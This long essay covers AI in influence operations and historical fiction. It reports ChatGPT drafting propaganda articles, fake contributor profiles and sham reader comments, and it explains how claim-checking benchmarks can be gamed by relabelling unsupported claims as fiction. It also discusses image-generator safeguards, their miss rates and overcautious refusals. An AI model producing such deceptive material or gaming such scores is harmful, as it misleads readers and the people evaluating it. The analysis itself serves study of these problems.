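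Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* reports that the operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to compare the draft with a publication's submission requirements and suggest edits. After approving the changes, they asked for an email pitching the article to the editor. Once the article was published, they also asked for social media comments that would look like readers' reactions, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*.

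Ahmed calls the articles "fabricated news stories", and Infobae reports that ChatGPT generated them. Digital Trends' account suggests that the chatbot edited existing drafts of at least some of them. The headlines quoted in the press, such as "The Iran War and the Collapse of Western Moral Credibility", are typical of opinion and analysis. The evidence that the bylines were false is much stronger than the evidence that the articles contained false facts. A sincere American writer could have published many of the same arguments, but readers would have judged the articles differently had they known that people in Iran were submitting them under false names.

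A contributor's profile is a factual form that gives a name, a nationality, a career and a photograph. ChatGPT wrote the biography of one of the seven contributors. Another, Ervin B. Hoskins, was supposedly an American freelance writer. According to OpenAI's verification tool, his portrait was made with the company's image tools. He had accounts on X and Instagram, and Instagram's transparency page placed his account there in Iran.

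The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly in a Florida county of about 15,000 people, ran a column by Hoskins warning that Americans would be paying for the war long after the fighting ended. The editor, David Adlerstein, told the Washington Post that it came from PeaceVoice, a small progressive think tank in Oregon that had sent the Star material for years. He didn't normally run PeaceVoice columns in such a Republican area, but he found this one thoughtful and free of strident attacks on President Trump. Because he knew PeaceVoice, he didn't check who Hoskins was.

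KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Daily Kos, a progressive news site, lets anyone who signs up post in its community section without prior review. Middle East Monitor in London published at least 21 articles by four of the false authors, according to NBC News. Both sites later said they had removed the articles.

OpenAI rated the articles a 4, the third-highest level on the Brookings Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. The social media comments got little engagement and a rating of 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. Neither rating measures how many readers changed their minds. OpenAI thinks a commercial firm probably ran the campaign for hire, but it couldn't identify the firm or establish whether the Iranian government was involved.

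It is also unclear how much AI helped the operation. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago a similar Iranian campaign would have struggled much more to write prose that legitimate outlets would publish. OpenAI noted that the methods largely resembled those used before generative AI. Both can be right, since people could invent a journalist without AI, but writing dozens of fluent English articles under his name used to take much more work.

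### Real events and false achievements

OpenAI's report also covers a Russian operation in Latin America. Its operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and used false official messages to trick schools into holding activities that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. Polish media picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. A reporter who described the school event accurately could still have misled readers about why it happened.

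The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, they sometimes asked the chatbot to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI couldn't corroborate everything in these reports. The operators knowingly filled gaps in their reports with false claims, whereas Buscaglia didn't notice that the model had done so.

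### What the editors took on trust

The Sun-Times and the Port St. Joe Star made nearly the same mistake. Each trusted a supplier it had used for years instead of checking the material. The writer's intent made little difference at this stage, because the supplier's reputation helped both a careless writer and a paid propagandist.

The two cases call for different checks. Looking up the titles would have exposed the reading list, but checking every fact in Hoskins's column might have turned up nothing wrong. Adlerstein would have had to find out whether Hoskins existed, for example by asking for a video call or calling an editor who had worked with him. Even a video call may soon not be enough, because generated video is improving quickly.

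Sometimes an editor can't tell which kind of case it is. In 2025 Business Insider and Wired withdrew articles published under the name "Margaux Blanchard" that appeared to be AI-generated, and it remained unclear who was behind the name. The editors didn't need to know the motive to withdraw the articles, because nobody could answer for their contents.

### Chatbots that speak as historical figures

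A chatbot can also speak as a real person. Joseph Ettor helped lead the Lawrence strike, and the authorities jailed him in January 1912 over the killing of a woman during the unrest. A teacher might tell a chatbot to answer as Ettor and let her class interview it.

The exercise has advantages. Pupils have to think of their own questions and can follow up on an answer that puzzles them, which a textbook doesn't allow. Some who would never read a trial transcript might enjoy questioning the defendant.

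When someone asks Ettor how he felt on his first night in jail, the answer that fits the role is an invented memory. A historian without a source would say that nobody knows, but a model playing Ettor would break character by saying so, because Ettor himself would have known. Quotations were only one part of the news report, but every answer in this interview is presented as the words of a real person. A model trained to be polite and to avoid prejudice may also make people from the past sound more agreeable than they were, which matters most when the figure is someone like a camp commandant.

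Tacitus's audience knew that historians invented speeches, but pupils may not know that chatbots invent them too, especially if the same chatbot has just given them correct dates.

An error rate that counts only contradictions can miss much of this problem. A class might compare 20 answers from an interview with the sources and find that the sources support 12, contradict 2 and don't address the other 6. The error rate would be 10%, but 40% of the answers would have no support. The feelings and private conversations that make the interview vivid are likely to be among the six that nobody can check.

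The National Holocaust Centre reduced this risk by building its AI-assisted versions of survivors from recorded interviews. A system that can only select from what the person said leaves some questions unanswered, but it doesn't invent statements for them. Ettor left no such interview, so his chatbot would have to work from documents such as speeches and court records. When these don't answer a pupil's question, it could step out of character and say that its next answer is a guess.

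## Separating checkable claims from imagined ones

A teacher can compare 20 answers from an Ettor chatbot with the sources by hand. Developers who compare models have thousands of long texts to check, so they mostly use programs that follow four steps:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Decide which claims are checkable, meaning that they are about the real world and evidence could confirm or refute them.
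3. Search for evidence about each checkable claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports it.

The basic score is then

score = supported claims ÷ all claims

The second step matters most for text that contains fiction, because it determines which claims the program counts. If the program counts every claim, a good historical novel gets a very poor score, but if it dismisses too many claims as fiction, it misses real errors.

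### From checking everything to checking selectively

Early methods hardly had a second step. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. They split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Annotators then checked every fact against Wikipedia. For a text y with a set of facts A, the score is

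f(y) = facts in A that Wikipedia supports ÷ all facts in A

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the requests it answers. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, the older InstructGPT 42.5%, and Perplexity's system, which could search the web, 71.5%.

The formula gives every fact equal weight and assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports it. Biographies fit these assumptions fairly well. Even so, some facts didn't belong in the count, and annotators marked them "Irrelevant", for instance when they had nothing to do with the person. These facts stayed in the denominator. For ChatGPT, the shares were 50.0% supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant (the rest were refusals to answer), which gives

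50.0 ÷ (50.0 + 27.5 + 8.3) = 58.3%

Without the irrelevant facts, the score would have been 64.5%. The choice of what to count therefore changed the score by six points, even for plain biographies, which did not call for any fiction.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. Its best variants gave each system an overall score within two percentage points of its human score, but their verdicts on single facts were less reliable.

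SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, searched Google instead of Wikipedia. It also had a language model rewrite vague claims to make sense alone, then remove those irrelevant to the question. This last check is the closest SAFE comes to a rule for uncheckable claims, but it tests for relevance, and an invented spinner is relevant to a story about the Lawrence strike. The check also made mistakes on ordinary text. When Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) applied it to five texts in *VERISCORE*, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of those it removed were relevant.

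Song and colleagues' method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states in the real world. Its instructions exclude stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions and advice. Annotators preferred its extracted claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. After extraction, a language model judges each claim against up to ten Google results. The freely available version reached an F1 score of 0.841 against human verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses.

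VeriScore is one of the few methods that researchers have tried on fiction. It found 2.08 checkable claims per sentence in generated biographies, but only 0.03 in stories, or about one claim in a typical 34-sentence story. The low rate for stories is encouraging, but the story prompts had openly fictional premises, and the rate doesn't show how many real-world claims VeriScore missed. When the researchers read the claims it had extracted from GPT-4o's stories, they found that 71% could be checked. The rest were fiction or something else that no evidence could settle.

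Historical fiction is probably harder. The extractor's instructions exclude stories, but they treat biographical and historical texts as non-stories from which it should take facts. A story set in Lawrence in 1912 falls under both rules.

### Claimify and later methods

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, a method that sorts both whole sentences and parts of sentences by whether they can be checked. If only part of a sentence can be checked, a language model rewrites the sentence to keep just that part. Claimify then drops any ambiguous sentence if the question and surrounding text don't show which reading is right. It splits what remains into claims and puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

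Metropolitansky and Larson compared methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Annotators marked whether each of 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim, and 63% of the sentences in the final sample did. The researchers also had a language model split sentences into smaller details and judge whether each method kept the checkable details and left out the rest.

| Method | Rule for uncheckable content | Sentences sorted correctly | Claim-free sentences left alone | Details handled correctly |
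|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | None during extraction; a later check removes irrelevant claims | 65.0% | 6.5% | 74.6% |
| VeriScore | Extract only real-world events and states | 79.0% | 97.9% | 64.7% |
| Claimify | Cut uncheckable parts, drop ambiguous sentences | 91.8% | 88.3% | 87.9% |

SAFE extracted something from nearly every sentence, including most of those that contained no claim. The comparison seems to have left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of these extractions. VeriScore almost never extracted anything from sentences without claims, but it captured only 56% of the checkable details, compared with 88% for Claimify. In a partly fictional text, SAFE would tend to check the invented characters and VeriScore to miss real errors.

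Claimify has the best balance, but its designers also designed the test and ran every method on the same GPT-4o model. The Copilot answers came from web searches, so they contained few invented characters. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest also testing on political speeches and social media, but fiction would be a harder test.

Researchers still use these approaches. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure. *VeriFastScore* (2025) offers a faster version with the same definition of a checkable claim. Other recent work tries to split text more reliably. *ElementCheck* (2026) checks elements within a sentence instead of fully splitting it, since the way a program divides a text can affect its verdicts. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tells its extractor to copy even implausible claims exactly, because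 a paraphrase could silently correct the error that the program is supposed to find.

These schemes often don't account for invented content. The extraction prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) sorts claims into factual, numerical, historical, definition and other. A fictional mill worker's job in 1912 would presumably count as historical. *SciClaims* (2025), a system for biomedical text, has its extractor leave out narrative context. That is sensible for a medical paper, but in a story, narrative context shows that a character is invented.

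### Ten claims from one story

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a very short story about the Lawrence strike and adds that the history has to be right. The answer (made up for this example) reads:

> In January 1912 textile workers in Lawrence, many of them women, went on strike over a pay cut. Joseph Ettor helped lead them. He was in jail before the end of the month, and a jury convicted him that autumn. He had lent his scarf to Rosa Bianchi, a spinner, in the first week of the strike. She hid it from her husband and dreamed of Naples.

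| | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Textile workers in Lawrence went on strike in January 1912 | True |
| 2 | Many of them were women | True |
| 3 | They went on strike over a pay cut | True |
| 4 | Joseph Ettor helped lead the strike | True |
| 5 | Ettor was in jail before the end of January | True |
| 6 | A jury convicted Ettor that autumn | False, but meant as fact |
| 7 | Rosa Bianchi was a spinner in Lawrence | Invented for the story |
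| 8 | Ettor lent her his scarf in the first week | Invented for the story |
| 9 | She hid it from her husband | Invented for the story |
| 10 | She dreamed of Naples | Invented for the story |

The jury actually acquitted Ettor, in November 1912. Five claims are true, so the score depends entirely on which of the other five the program counts:

| What the program counts | Score |
|---|---|
| All ten claims | 5/10 = 50% |
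| The six claims about the real world | 5/6 = 83% |
| Those six and Bianchi's job | 5/7 = 71% |
| Only the five true claims, with the conviction dismissed as fiction | 5/5 = 100% |

The second row correctly answers the teacher's question about how accurate the history is. The first treats the story as a failed news report. The last looks best but is the most harmful, because it could lead a pupil to believe that a court found a real man guilty.

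Sorting mistakes can also cancel out. Let T be the number of true real-world claims and F the number of false ones. If the program wrongly counts w invented claims and wrongly dismisses h false ones as fiction, then

score = T ÷ (T + F − h + w)

With T = 5, F = 1, h = 1 and w = 1, the program wrongly checks Bianchi's job and wrongly ignores Ettor's conviction, but still reports the correct score of 5/6. An average score that agrees with human judges is therefore weak evidence that a program correctly separates imagined claims from checkable ones.

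Anyone who wants a high score also has a reason to classify unsupported claims as fiction, since doing so always raises the score as long as some claims have support. A report that lists the claims in all three groups (five supported, one false, four set aside as invented) removes most of this temptation, because readers can check the four and object if Ettor's conviction is among them.

Even the count of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A program could extract "Rosa Bianchi had a husband" as an eleventh claim, which would lower the raw score to 5/11. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural stopping point, since a claim about a plastic bag ban in California could yield the claim that California exists. If the invented claims are left out, splitting them further doesn't change the score, but splitting the historical claims still can. If a program separated the strike from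 its date, 5/6 would become 6/7.

### Why the sorting goes wrong

The story above is easy to check because the history comes before the fiction, but novelists usually mix the two. If the chatbot had written "Rosa Bianchi wept when the jury convicted Ettor", one sentence would contain both invented grief and a false verdict. A program that dismissed the whole sentence as fiction would miss the false verdict and produce the perfect score of 5/5. Claimify's rewriting is meant for mixed sentences, and here it should keep the verdict and drop the weeping. But if it can't determine whether part of a sentence reports a fact or adds the writer's interpretation, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear and checkable parts. That rule makes sense for a Copilot answer, but it could remove many checkable claims from fiction, where a narrator's statements and a character's beliefs are often hard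 to separate.

Attributing invented acts to real people causes a different problem. "Ettor was in jail" and "Ettor lent her his scarf" have the same subject and a similar form, but only the first is meant as history. VeriScore instructs its extractor to focus on named entities and numbers, so a real name probably makes an invented act more likely to count as a fact. Some invented acts do deserve scrutiny. Lending a scarf is harmless, but a story in which Ettor takes a bribe from the mill owners could mislead readers about him even if they know it is a novel.

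Searching for evidence can't always show which claims are fiction. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 extracted claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so an invented detail gets the same label as a true event that nobody has written about online. One inconclusive claim, that archaeologists had unearthed Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon", reads like the opening of a story, but the search results couldn't show whether it was fiction.

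A coincidence can make an invented claim look true. If a census listed a Rosa Bianchi who worked as a spinner in Lawrence, a program might mark claim 7 as supported and raise the score to 6/7. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a similar error, in which a program could treat a page about a building architect called John Miller as support for the claim that "Miller" was an architect, although the original sentence was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy.

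The same claim can also change status during a conversation. After reading the story, the teacher might ask the chatbot to turn it into a timeline for a worksheet. If Bianchi appears in the timeline, she becomes a false historical fact, and 5/7, which was the wrong score for the story, is the right one for the worksheet (assuming the other invented claims drop out). Claimify takes one question and one answer as input. If it received the timeline with the teacher's request for a timeline, it would probably check Bianchi, as it should. If it received the timeline with only the original request for a story, it might wrongly leave her out.

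Text copied without its prompt is harder still to check, because nothing shows that the original request was for a story. Claim extractors can also remove this context when they rewrite sentences to stand alone. "In a short story, Rosa Bianchi was a spinner" is true, in the sense that Lewis tried to explain for statements about Sherlock Holmes, but "Rosa Bianchi was a spinner" is not. Metropolitansky and Larson propose a useful test, in which a program checks the claim as extracted, checks it again with all the missing context added, and compares the verdicts. If they differ, the omitted context mattered. The test wasn't designed for fiction, but by its logic a checker should never drop the words "in a short story".

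### Developers' rules on honesty and role play

Companies that train chatbots have to make the same distinction, because a rule against all false statements would forbid novels. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it talks to, and that this includes white lies. These norms apply only to sincere assertions. They don't cover a "performative assertion", which both parties know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Claude can therefore write a persuasive essay, play a role or even tell a lie that the user has asked for without being dishonest.

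This is close to Searle's account of pretended assertion, with the requirement that both sides know about the pretence. The teacher knows that Bianchi is invented, so the sentences about her are performative. The sentence about Ettor's conviction is not performative, because the teacher asked for accurate history and will read it as such. If a pupil asks for a newspaper report on the march and believes that the people quoted in it existed, the sentences about those people don't meet the requirement either, though the wording may be identical.

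An honesty rule still doesn't catch every false claim. Anthropic asks Claude to assert only what it believes to be true, so if the model learned the wrong verdict from its training data, the claim about Ettor is a mistake and not a lie. It could help that Claude is also asked to admit uncertainty and to avoid creating false impressions through framing or implication. A model unsure about the trial could leave out the verdict without weakening the story much.

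OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its formal framework for model behaviour (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The February 2025 version includes the rules "Do not lie" and "Be creative", and one on stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions (thezvi, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists factual accuracy and creativity together as basic standards of competence. The ways to limit damage from a model's errors in the October 2025 version include expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make informed decisions (OpenAI, 2025).

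Anthropic's distinction explains more clearly why Bianchi is not a lie. OpenAI's accuracy standard covers Ettor's conviction more directly, because an honest mistake is still inaccurate. A story with correct history needs both. These documents describe what the companies want from their models, but they don't show how often the models comply.

A model can't determine which facts a writer wants to keep from a rule about lying or accuracy alone. In a comment on the newsletter thezvi, a reader who objected to a default against false statements gave the example of a historical novelist. The novelist might want to be told that nobody can reload a musket lying down, but not that the Duke of Wellington was at the other end of the battlefield at that moment. The reader added that another writer might want the opposite.

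Invented details can also mislead readers who were never part of the conversation. thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* accepts false statements where people have agreed to them, as players do in the board game Diplomacy, but someone who finds the Lawrence story pasted into a forum has made no such agreement. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only Claude's own assertions, so a request for a text that might deceive third parties falls under its rules on avoiding harm. Under those rules, Claude has to weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone is using it "as a shield", and it usually cannot verify the person's intent.

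### Asking, explaining and marking

The simplest remedy is for the chatbot to ask whether the events and the real people should be accurate. That one short question would settle the musket problem for most writers. But if one story request in 20 ends up as a source of facts, asking every time would interrupt 19 people to help one. It makes more sense to ask when a request names a real person or event and leaves the purpose unclear, and again when the purpose changes. When the teacher asks for a timeline, for example, it is a good time to mention that Bianchi never existed.

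Asking only helps the person who answers. For later readers, historical novelists often add an author's note that explains what they invented. (Anthropic's rules allow something slightly similar, since Claude may add a caveat that a persuasive essay doesn't reflect its own views.) A chatbot could write one for the Lawrence story:

> The strike, the pay cut, and Ettor's arrest and conviction are historical. Rosa Bianchi and the scarf are invented.

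This note sorts every claim correctly but still contains the error. It probably makes the error worse, because a reader who had wondered whether the conviction was invented for the story now has an apparently sincere assurance that it was real. A model that gets a fact wrong in a story is likely to get it wrong in the note too, unless it searches for evidence before writing the note.

The note is still useful to a fact-checker because it reduces the claims to check from ten to six, and the author has committed to those six as fact. A program could check only those six before the reader sees the story, find that the jury acquitted Ettor, and correct both the note and the story. This avoids the hardest part of the process, guessing from the text alone what the writer meant as fact. Such notes work best when the writer is honest, because a user could disguise a false report as fiction by listing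 every damaging claim as invented.

A note at the end also gets lost easily when someone copies a paragraph from the story, just as a film excerpt loses a notice in the end credits. Marks within the text survive copying better. Claimify's square brackets show how this could work, although they mark what the program has inferred and not what a writer has made up:

> In the first week Ettor [had lent his scarf to Rosa Bianchi, a spinner. She hid it from her husband and dreamed of Naples.]

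The brackets have to start in the middle of a sentence because it mentions both Ettor, who was real, and an invented loan. Few people would want to read a novel marked this way, but it could work quite well for a worksheet, especially if pupils first try to place the brackets themselves. A chatbot could also keep two copies, a clean one for reading and a marked one for anyone who wants to reuse the text, much as a museum keeps its paradata separate from the picture on the wall. The marked copy would still need checking, since bracketing the invented parts wouldn't correct the verdict on Ettor.

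## When image generators refuse, and what they offer instead

Brackets can separate the invented parts of a story from the rest, but a picture has no obvious place for them. Companies that run image generators have relied mostly on refusals, in which the system declines all or part of a request. The system has to decide before anyone has put the picture on a book cover, in a lesson or in an unlabelled post, although whether the picture of the Lawrence strikers was acceptable depended on which of these uses it was put to.

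### What the checks have to go on

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published on 8 September 2026, describes several checks, each of which can stop the process. A language model first compares the wording of a request with OpenAI's policies. If the request passes, a second model examines the text together with any uploaded pictures, then examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

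The first check examines only the text of the request. A teacher who asks for "a photograph of soldiers driving back strikers in Lawrence in 1912, for a history lesson" supplies a place, a date, a violent scene and a purpose. But anyone can type "for a history lesson". If the phrase helped requests pass, forgers would soon add it, but ignoring it would mean giving the teacher the same answer as a forger.

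Uploaded pictures add information about real people to a request. "Put him in handcuffs" is harmless in a request for a crime novel's cover, and so is an ordinary portrait of a mayor, but together they produce a picture of an arrest that never happened. Analysing the text and the picture together can catch this, but it can't establish whether the mayor agreed to the image or requested it himself.

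Image generators can't always tell how old the person in an upload is. When OpenAI launched image generation in its GPT-4o model in March 2025, it didn't let users edit photorealistic pictures of children, so it needed a program to recognise them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a test of that program on close to 4,000 pictures. The program found 97% of the photorealistic children, but one in five of the pictures it classified as photorealistic children were something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, which would have stopped some young-looking adults from editing pictures of themselves.

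The check on the finished picture can catch details nobody requested. If someone asks for a queue outside a polling station, for example, the model might invent a legible sign with the wrong closing time. But this check runs before the user writes a caption, so it can't account for someone posting a harmless picture of an empty polling station on election day with the words "voting suspended". OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit for bullying, which may be apparent only to the person it targets.

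OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives separate figures for the checks. OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules, and an AI grader judged the results. In thinking mode, where the model reasons about a request before drawing, so few pictures broke the rules that OpenAI ran the prompts again to get a larger sample.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
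|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |

If the two checks made independent mistakes in standard mode, both would miss

22.8% × 12.7% ≈ 2.9%

of the offending pictures. They actually missed 3.9%, so some pictures are hard for both. The lower rates in thinking mode probably have a similar cause, since the model had already avoided many of the obvious violations. None of these figures covers the empty polling station, because a grader who saw only the picture would find nothing wrong with it.

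### Written rules about real people and events

The companies' written rules deal more directly with purpose. The latest version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) takes effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers what users may do, and its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* cover what the chatbot should avoid producing. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* apply even to pictures users make in private. xAI, which makes Grok, now has a policy under the name SpaceXSI (2026). Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) quotes Meta's promises about Muse Image, a generator it launched in July 2026. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), at Princeton, compared the companies' election policies but did not test how well they work.

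| Company | Real people | Real events |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use of a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | No deceit, election interference or efforts to discourage voting |
| Google | No impersonation of anyone, living or dead, without disclosure and in order to deceive | No misleading claims about democratic processes in order to deceive; no dangerously inaccurate news about ongoing violence |
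| Midjourney | Nothing that could harass or defame; no inflammatory pictures of public figures | No misinformation, campaign pictures or attempts to influence elections |
| xAI | No deceptive impersonation, defamation or "false light" | No fabricated records or evidence; no clause on elections or news |
| Meta | Says Muse Image blocks violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people | No election policy for its AI that Prem and Kshirsagar could find |

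(False light is a term from American privacy law for publicity that gives an offensive and misleading impression of someone.)

Suppose someone makes a photorealistic portrait of a long-dead poet as a tribute and forgets to label it. The portrait doesn't break Google's rule, because its maker didn't intend to deceive anyone. It might still break OpenAI's, because that rule concerns the effect on viewers and the poet can't consent. Google's wording is aimed at disinformation, while OpenAI's also covers some unintentional misinformation.

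A filter can't directly apply a rule that depends on the user's purpose or the viewers' reaction, because neither is in the picture. Midjourney partly acknowledges this by warning that an input its system lets through is not necessarily allowed. A filter can also block requests that qualify for an exception. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, but an automatic check can't reliably tell that a request comes from a school. Midjourney's ban on gore includes pictures of shooting or bombing someone and lists no exception for teaching, so an illustrator who generated a massacre scene for a textbook would break it.

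The rules protect real people better than real events. They barely cover events other than elections, and *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* describes a generator that readily drew a plane flying into the twin towers. Rules about likenesses may not cover the invented portraits of Auschwitz victims, which attach real names to made-up faces. The companies would then have to rely on general bans on deceit.

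### Letting public figures opt out

OpenAI's older DALL·E generators were supposed to block every picture of a public figure. Midjourney blocked pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2024 US election, according to PBS's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump*. Such a rule is fairly easy to enforce because it depends only on who is in the picture, but it blocks a caricature as well as a fake photo of an arrest.

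In March 2025 OpenAI dropped its blanket block on images of adult public figures. GPT-4o could draw them as long as the picture followed the company's other rules, such as those on violence and sexual content, and those who objected could opt out. OpenAI said the change made room for educational, historical, satirical and political speech. The company still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18, and it added a refusal for requests for images in the style of a living artist.

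In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang (2025), writing as OpenAI's head of model behaviour, explained that the company didn't want to decide who was "important enough" for protection, so it let anyone its models could depict decide whether to allow it. She also argued that companies overlook what is lost when a model refuses, because nobody sees the jokes and lessons that people would otherwise have made. Some refusals were themselves insulting, such as the model's past refusal to "make this person heavier", which implied that being heavy was offensive. She added that swastikas have a place in genuine teaching, so OpenAI was working on ways to refuse only harmful uses.

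Jang is right that refusals leave little evidence of what users lose. Her contrast between everyday benefits and "hypothetical worst-case scenarios" is less convincing, because much of the harm from pictures of real people is real but falls short of the worst case. The two men named Steve Grove, for example, got into trouble because users had asked Grok for one plausible face. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason for the change. The Decoder pointed out that xAI and other competitors imposed fewer restrictions, which could have put pressure on OpenAI.

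An opt-out has its own weaknesses. In *Introducing 4o image generation*, Willison wondered whether public figures would rush to use it. Politicians can opt out to avoid mockery as easily as to prevent forgeries, so the list protects consent better than it protects satire. The dead can't opt out, and most private people wouldn't think to. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) therefore required explicit consent for edits of real people's photographs, though the system has to rely on the user's word that consent was given.

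Later events suggest that people are uneasy about having to opt out. In October 2025 OpenAI barred celebrity likenesses from its video app Sora after the actor Bryan Cranston objected to deepfakes of himself, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). (OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026.) Meta's Muse Image let users make pictures of anyone with a public Instagram profile who hadn't opted out, without notifying that person. Meta dropped the feature within days, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026).

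### Drawing the scene as a cartoon

Instead of refusing a request for a photorealistic scene, an image generator can provide a drawing or cartoon, which is called stylisation. OpenAI announced in a 20 October 2026 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that it now does this for pictures that show election interference or may discourage voting. It wants to reduce the risk that people mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while leaving room for illustration and social commentary. A Tom's Guide reporter asked for a photorealistic picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and got an illustration (*ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes*, 2026).

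A stylised picture still contains invented detail about a real subject, but it no longer looks like a record. Much satire works well in this form, since newspapers have mocked politicians in drawings for centuries. A teacher can also still use such a picture to show pupils how ballot-stuffing works. But stylisation rules out satire that depends on looking like a news photograph, and lessons in which pupils practise on realistic fakes.

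A cartoon can also contain a false statement. If it shows a notice with the wrong voting date, readers may believe the date without believing that the notice exists. OpenAI's bans on election interference therefore still apply to cartoons. The system also has to recognise the scene, but a photorealistic image of a man carrying a box out of a school has no obvious link to elections until someone adds a caption about stolen ballots. A user who gets a cartoon can take it to another company's generator and ask for a realistic version.

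Style also matters for scenes from the past. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić found that one model drew most of its 19th-century scenes as engravings, which many newspapers of that century used to illustrate events. A generated engraving of a riot at the polls in 1850 could pass for a newspaper illustration from the time, so a modern cartoon style would be safer.

### Leaving out the incriminating detail

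A system can also draw the scene without the part that breaks the rules. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to "safely transform" adversarial requests, which is why only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that one of its two models answered 77.0% of adversarial prompts with a safe picture and that the checks blocked another 21.9%. The checks blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 16.3% of those about violence and gore. Nearly all the other violence and gore prompts ended in a safe picture. Some of these pictures may be safe because the prompt failed to provoke a violation, so the figures don't show how often the model changed a scene.

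Many users wouldn't mind such a change. Someone who wants a picture of a busy polling station for a poster loses little if the model leaves out a fight in the queue. Satirists lose more, because the omitted detail is often the joke. For example, a satirist might ask for a minister with his arm in the ballot box and get a minister standing next to it.

Replacing a violent historical scene with a milder one can be worse than refusing to generate it. On 24 February 1912, police at the Lawrence railway station beat and arrested women who were trying to send their children to families in Philadelphia. If a pupil asked for a picture of this and got policemen standing calmly on a platform, she would get a false idea of the day and have no reason to doubt it, whereas a refusal would at least have sent her to another source.

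The system could tell the user what it left out. OpenAI doesn't say in its system card whether thinking mode does this. A message would solve the pupil's problem, but anyone she sent the picture to without the message still wouldn't know what was missing.

### Marking the scene as fictional

The generator could also draw the scene as requested and mark it as fictional within the image, for example by printing "County of Nowhere" on the ballot box or "fictional scene" on a strip across the picture.

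In 2023, Midjourney banned an artist named Brown, who had made a series of pictures of politicians cheating. According to Futurism, he said that he had never presented them as real but knew that others had shared some of them out of context. Futurism's writer thought a rule with no exceptions was justified. A mark inside each picture might have been enough, because it would have stayed with the picture when people shared it without Brown's explanation.

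Such a mark would allow photorealistic satire and give teachers realistic material. But viewers may overlook a small sign or take it for background clutter, while a large one spoils deadpan satire, which relies on the audience working out the joke. "County of Nowhere" also means nothing to someone who doesn't read English. Anyone who wants to deceive can crop the mark out or have a generator paint over it. Even viewers who read it may conclude that, although the county is made up, ballot-stuffing of this kind is common, much like readers in the "fiction" label experiments that Friend cites.

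### What a filter costs

Suppose a generator receives 1,000 requests for pictures of real people and events, and 50 of them are meant to deceive. A filter that stops 90% of the deceptive requests and 10% of the others will block

0.9 × 50 = 45 deceptive requests

0.1 × 950 = 95 legitimate requests

About two-thirds of the people the filter blocks have done nothing wrong, even though it correctly classifies 90% of both legitimate and deceptive requests. If only 5 requests in 1,000 were deceptive, about 96% of the people it blocked would be legitimate users.

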